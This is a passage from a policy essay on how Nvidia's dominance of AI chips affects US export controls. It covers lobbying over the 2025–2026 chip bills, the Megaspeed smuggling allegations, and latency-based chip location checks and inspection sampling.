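American export controls are the main test of this argument so far. The government sets limits on a chip's performance, and a company needs a licence to send anything above them to a restricted country. Nvidia's lawyers have to apply the rule to every order, and its sales staff and distributors have to check who the customers are, so the government doesn't have to contact the thousands of companies that might want a chip.

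The US government would struggle to supervise those companies directly. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist noted that the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

A concentrated market could also help a technical requirement spread. If the law required accelerators to report their location, Nvidia's engineers could write the software once and customers around the world would install it. If there were fifty vendors, the government would have to check fifty versions of that software.

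But a large vendor can design around a rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 was legal, and the government took a year to close the loophole.

Several other things can reduce what a rule on vendors achieves:

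| Weakness | How it reduces control | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| More vendors | More companies to license and inspect | Apply the rule to any chip above a set speed |
| In-house chips | No sale takes place, so a rule on sales doesn't apply | Apply the rule to large owners as well as sellers |
| Smuggling | The first buyer looks legitimate and passes the chips on | Check where chips are after delivery |
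| Remote access | The chip stays in a permitted country while a restricted customer rents it | Regulate cloud services |
| Chinese supply | Huawei doesn't need an American licence to sell in China | Restrict the machines and memory needed to make chips |

In-house chips are a smaller problem for regulators than Chinese chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a rule that applied only to Nvidia would cover about 65% of the world's AI computing power, and extending it to Google and Amazon, which are also American, would bring the total to almost 90%. The US government has no direct authority over Chinese supply, and its own export controls give Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei.

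### Money and motive

Dependence on one vendor also gives that vendor influence over the rules. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Akimitsu cites this work as a reason to care about concentration even when it does not raise prices.

Nvidia can afford to lobby against regulation. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight one of his bills. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia earns $5 million of gross profit in under eight minutes.

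Nvidia has less reason to oppose a ban on sales to China when chips are scarce, because the ban costs it much less than when it has chips to spare. But it still has reason to worry about later years, when supply may catch up and Chinese customers may have become used to Huawei's software.

The next table shows what became of the main measures by 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Nvidia's position | Status |
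|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Opposed | The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before its main requirements applied |
| H20 sales to China | Wanted to sell | Restricted in April 2025 and permitted again that summer, but few sales followed |
| H200 sales to China | Wanted to sell | Permitted case by case since January 2026, but Nvidia has reportedly stopped selling under licence |
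| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Opposed | Left out of the defence law in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Its trade association opposed it | Not yet law, but expected in this year's defence bill |
| Kill switches and backdoors | Opposed in August 2025 | None of the three chip bills, as reported, would require a kill switch |

#### The diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last week in office. The rule exempted 18 allies, limited chip exports to most other countries and continued to block China's access. Nvidia objected that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. The company also argued that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers.

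The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer scarce accelerators to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. In effect, Congress would have set part of Nvidia's allocation policy. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it. Faisal reports that Nvidia had lobbied for its removal with the White House's support.

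It is hard to tell how much Nvidia's lobbying mattered. The Trump administration had its own reasons to drop a Biden rule and promote American exports. It also restricted the H20 over Nvidia's objections, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result.

#### Sales to China

Trump reversed the H20 restriction in the summer of 2025 after meeting Jensen Huang, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. China's internet regulator then questioned the chip's security, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

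In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A January 2026 rule let officials consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements. The supply requirements addressed some of the same concerns as the GAIN AI Act.

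These payments give the government a financial interest in approving exports that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The sums seem small so far. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, about 2% of its revenue, and that it no longer sells H200s under licence.

#### Nvidia's reasons

Nvidia mainly argues that the United States is safer when other countries build AI on American technology. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that America should also get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He said the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

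The first argument, which Nvidia makes, relies on lock-in. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's work, which helps Huawei improve them more than if those developers kept writing software for Nvidia's. But selling to China would also give its developers more computing power now, and China could still promote Huawei, as it did when it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. The argument plausibly explains how Chinese demand for Huawei's chips might grow, but it doesn't settle whether slowing Huawei and keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia would justify giving them more computing power.

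Nvidia gave a different reason for opposing kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025, days after the Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He called a built-in kill switch "an open invitation for disaster" because hackers or hostile governments might learn to use it. The security objection is serious, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make it, since few foreign customers would want a chip that Washington could turn off.

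### What changed in November 2026

A concentrated chip market gives regulators fewer suppliers to oversee, but they must still track chips after they are sold. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

Huang has acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The claims that Megaspeed took part and that Nvidia knew remain allegations. Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he never gave the former executive confidential information. Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had found no sign that Huang broke the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

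The Justice Department is still criminally investigating Megaspeed. The Securities and Exchange Commission is examining whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026).

The first policy response to the scandal came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department released an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls, according to Dille (2026) in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The scandal also revived three bills that lawmakers had been trying to add to the defence bill since at least July, when Beijing objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

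- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

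Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the defence bill. Being part of that bill makes them fairly likely to pass, because Trump wants the defence spending and would find it hard to veto the whole package. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

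Nvidia's public position has changed considerably. In September it was reportedly lobbying to remove or soften the chip provisions, including the AI Overwatch Act. By 30 November it was saying it was confident that Congress, working with the administration, would limit which chips could go to countries of concern and how many. It also supported a law to back the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access. Bloomberg described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

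The hearings, investigations and likely legislation Nvidia faced could explain its change of position, as could the chip shortage, which had made Chinese sales less valuable. Nvidia might change its position again once it has more chips to sell. Trump's part in Huang's return suggests that the company still has powerful support in Washington, even though it is losing the argument in Congress.

### How to check where a chip is

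Export controls depend on knowing where chips go after the first sale. One method of verifying their location, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described in a 2024 study, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took. The random number prevents a smuggler from recording an old reply and using it again. The delay then sets a limit on the chip's distance from the server:

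distance ≤ round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of up to 100 kilometres. Using the speed of light in a vacuum gives a safer limit of 150 kilometres.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, even assuming the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away and the mainland is farther, so the chip isn't in either place. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the location further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

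The test is better at ruling out locations than at pinpointing a chip. Congestion or a roundabout cable route can make a nearby chip look distant, so a slow reply doesn't prove that someone has moved it. Near a border, a few milliseconds of processing time can make the result useless. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or on a network with no internet connection. The law would have to specify how long a chip could go without responding before its owner faced an inspection.

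A fast reply is strong evidence of a chip's location only if the chip's secret key is safe. If a smuggler extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Even a perfect location check can't show who is renting the chip, what model they are training or whether they have tested it for dangerous abilities, so a Chinese developer using a data centre in Malaysia would pass.

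#### Inspections and company reports

The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would allow inspections or statements from companies as well as signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Company statements are cheap but depend on honesty. Inspections can work with fairly small samples when a lot is missing. If a tenth of a data centre's chips have gone, an inspector who looks for 30 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing:

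1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the chance of detecting this falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. Signals could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, so the two methods work better together.

#### What Nvidia has offered

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can install to monitor their GPUs. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. At the time, the company wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

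The chip industry was more sceptical about compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, though Fleet Intelligence makes it believable.

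Nvidia now says it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equal to about 2% of the 4.5 to 5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's Blackwell line alone. Grunewald and Fist think smugglers took a similar number of chips into China in 2024 as the tool now covers.

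The requirement leaves out hyperscalers, American neoclouds and ordinary companies that buy their own servers, so a smuggler could pose as one of these. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, to appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to both the board and Huang, and to apply the remote access rules worldwide. Nvidia could weaken these company policies when attention fades. A law would be harder to reverse and would also bind its competitors.

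The new requirement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches. A location check reports where a chip is, and nothing in the November announcement would let anyone turn the chip off.

### Would more vendors make oversight harder?

More competition would add some work for regulators. Each vendor would need its own licences, audits and secure keys, and a careless vendor could attract customers that others had turned away. If competition also lowered prices, more developers could afford large clusters. A government could handle much of this by setting one performance limit and one technical standard for location checks. Supervising five or six American companies is still far easier than supervising thousands of buyers.

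Competition could also weaken lobbying. Suppose relaxing a rule would add $10 billion to the chip industry's profits. A vendor with 80% of the market would gain $8 billion and could justify paying for the whole campaign itself. If five vendors had equal shares, each would gain $2 billion and would prefer the others to pay. The economist Mancur Olson made this general argument in 1965. However, trade associations exist partly to solve this problem, and vendors that sell the same kind of product to the same foreign customers are likely to want the same rules. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that AMD joined Nvidia in lobbying against the chip provisions this year.

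Companies with different businesses may not oppose chip export limits as Nvidia does. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese customers for Nvidia's chips. Their support didn't save the bill, but it meant Congress had large technology companies on both sides of the argument. Google and Amazon also keep most of the accelerators they design in data centres they control, so they have less to lose from limits on selling chips to China. But they might fight a rule on training itself as hard as Nvidia, since they develop frontier models.

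On balance, more competition among companies subject to American law would probably help oversight a little. It would also make a strict penalty more credible, because the government could more easily suspend one of several vendors than one that supplied most of the country's AI computing power. Competition from Huawei is different, because American rules on vendors no longer reach the customers it wins.

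Regulators would still benefit from concentration in packaging, memory and lithography, however many companies designed chips. But Washington needs other governments' help to use this concentration. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the bill, which would now require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning the work outright.
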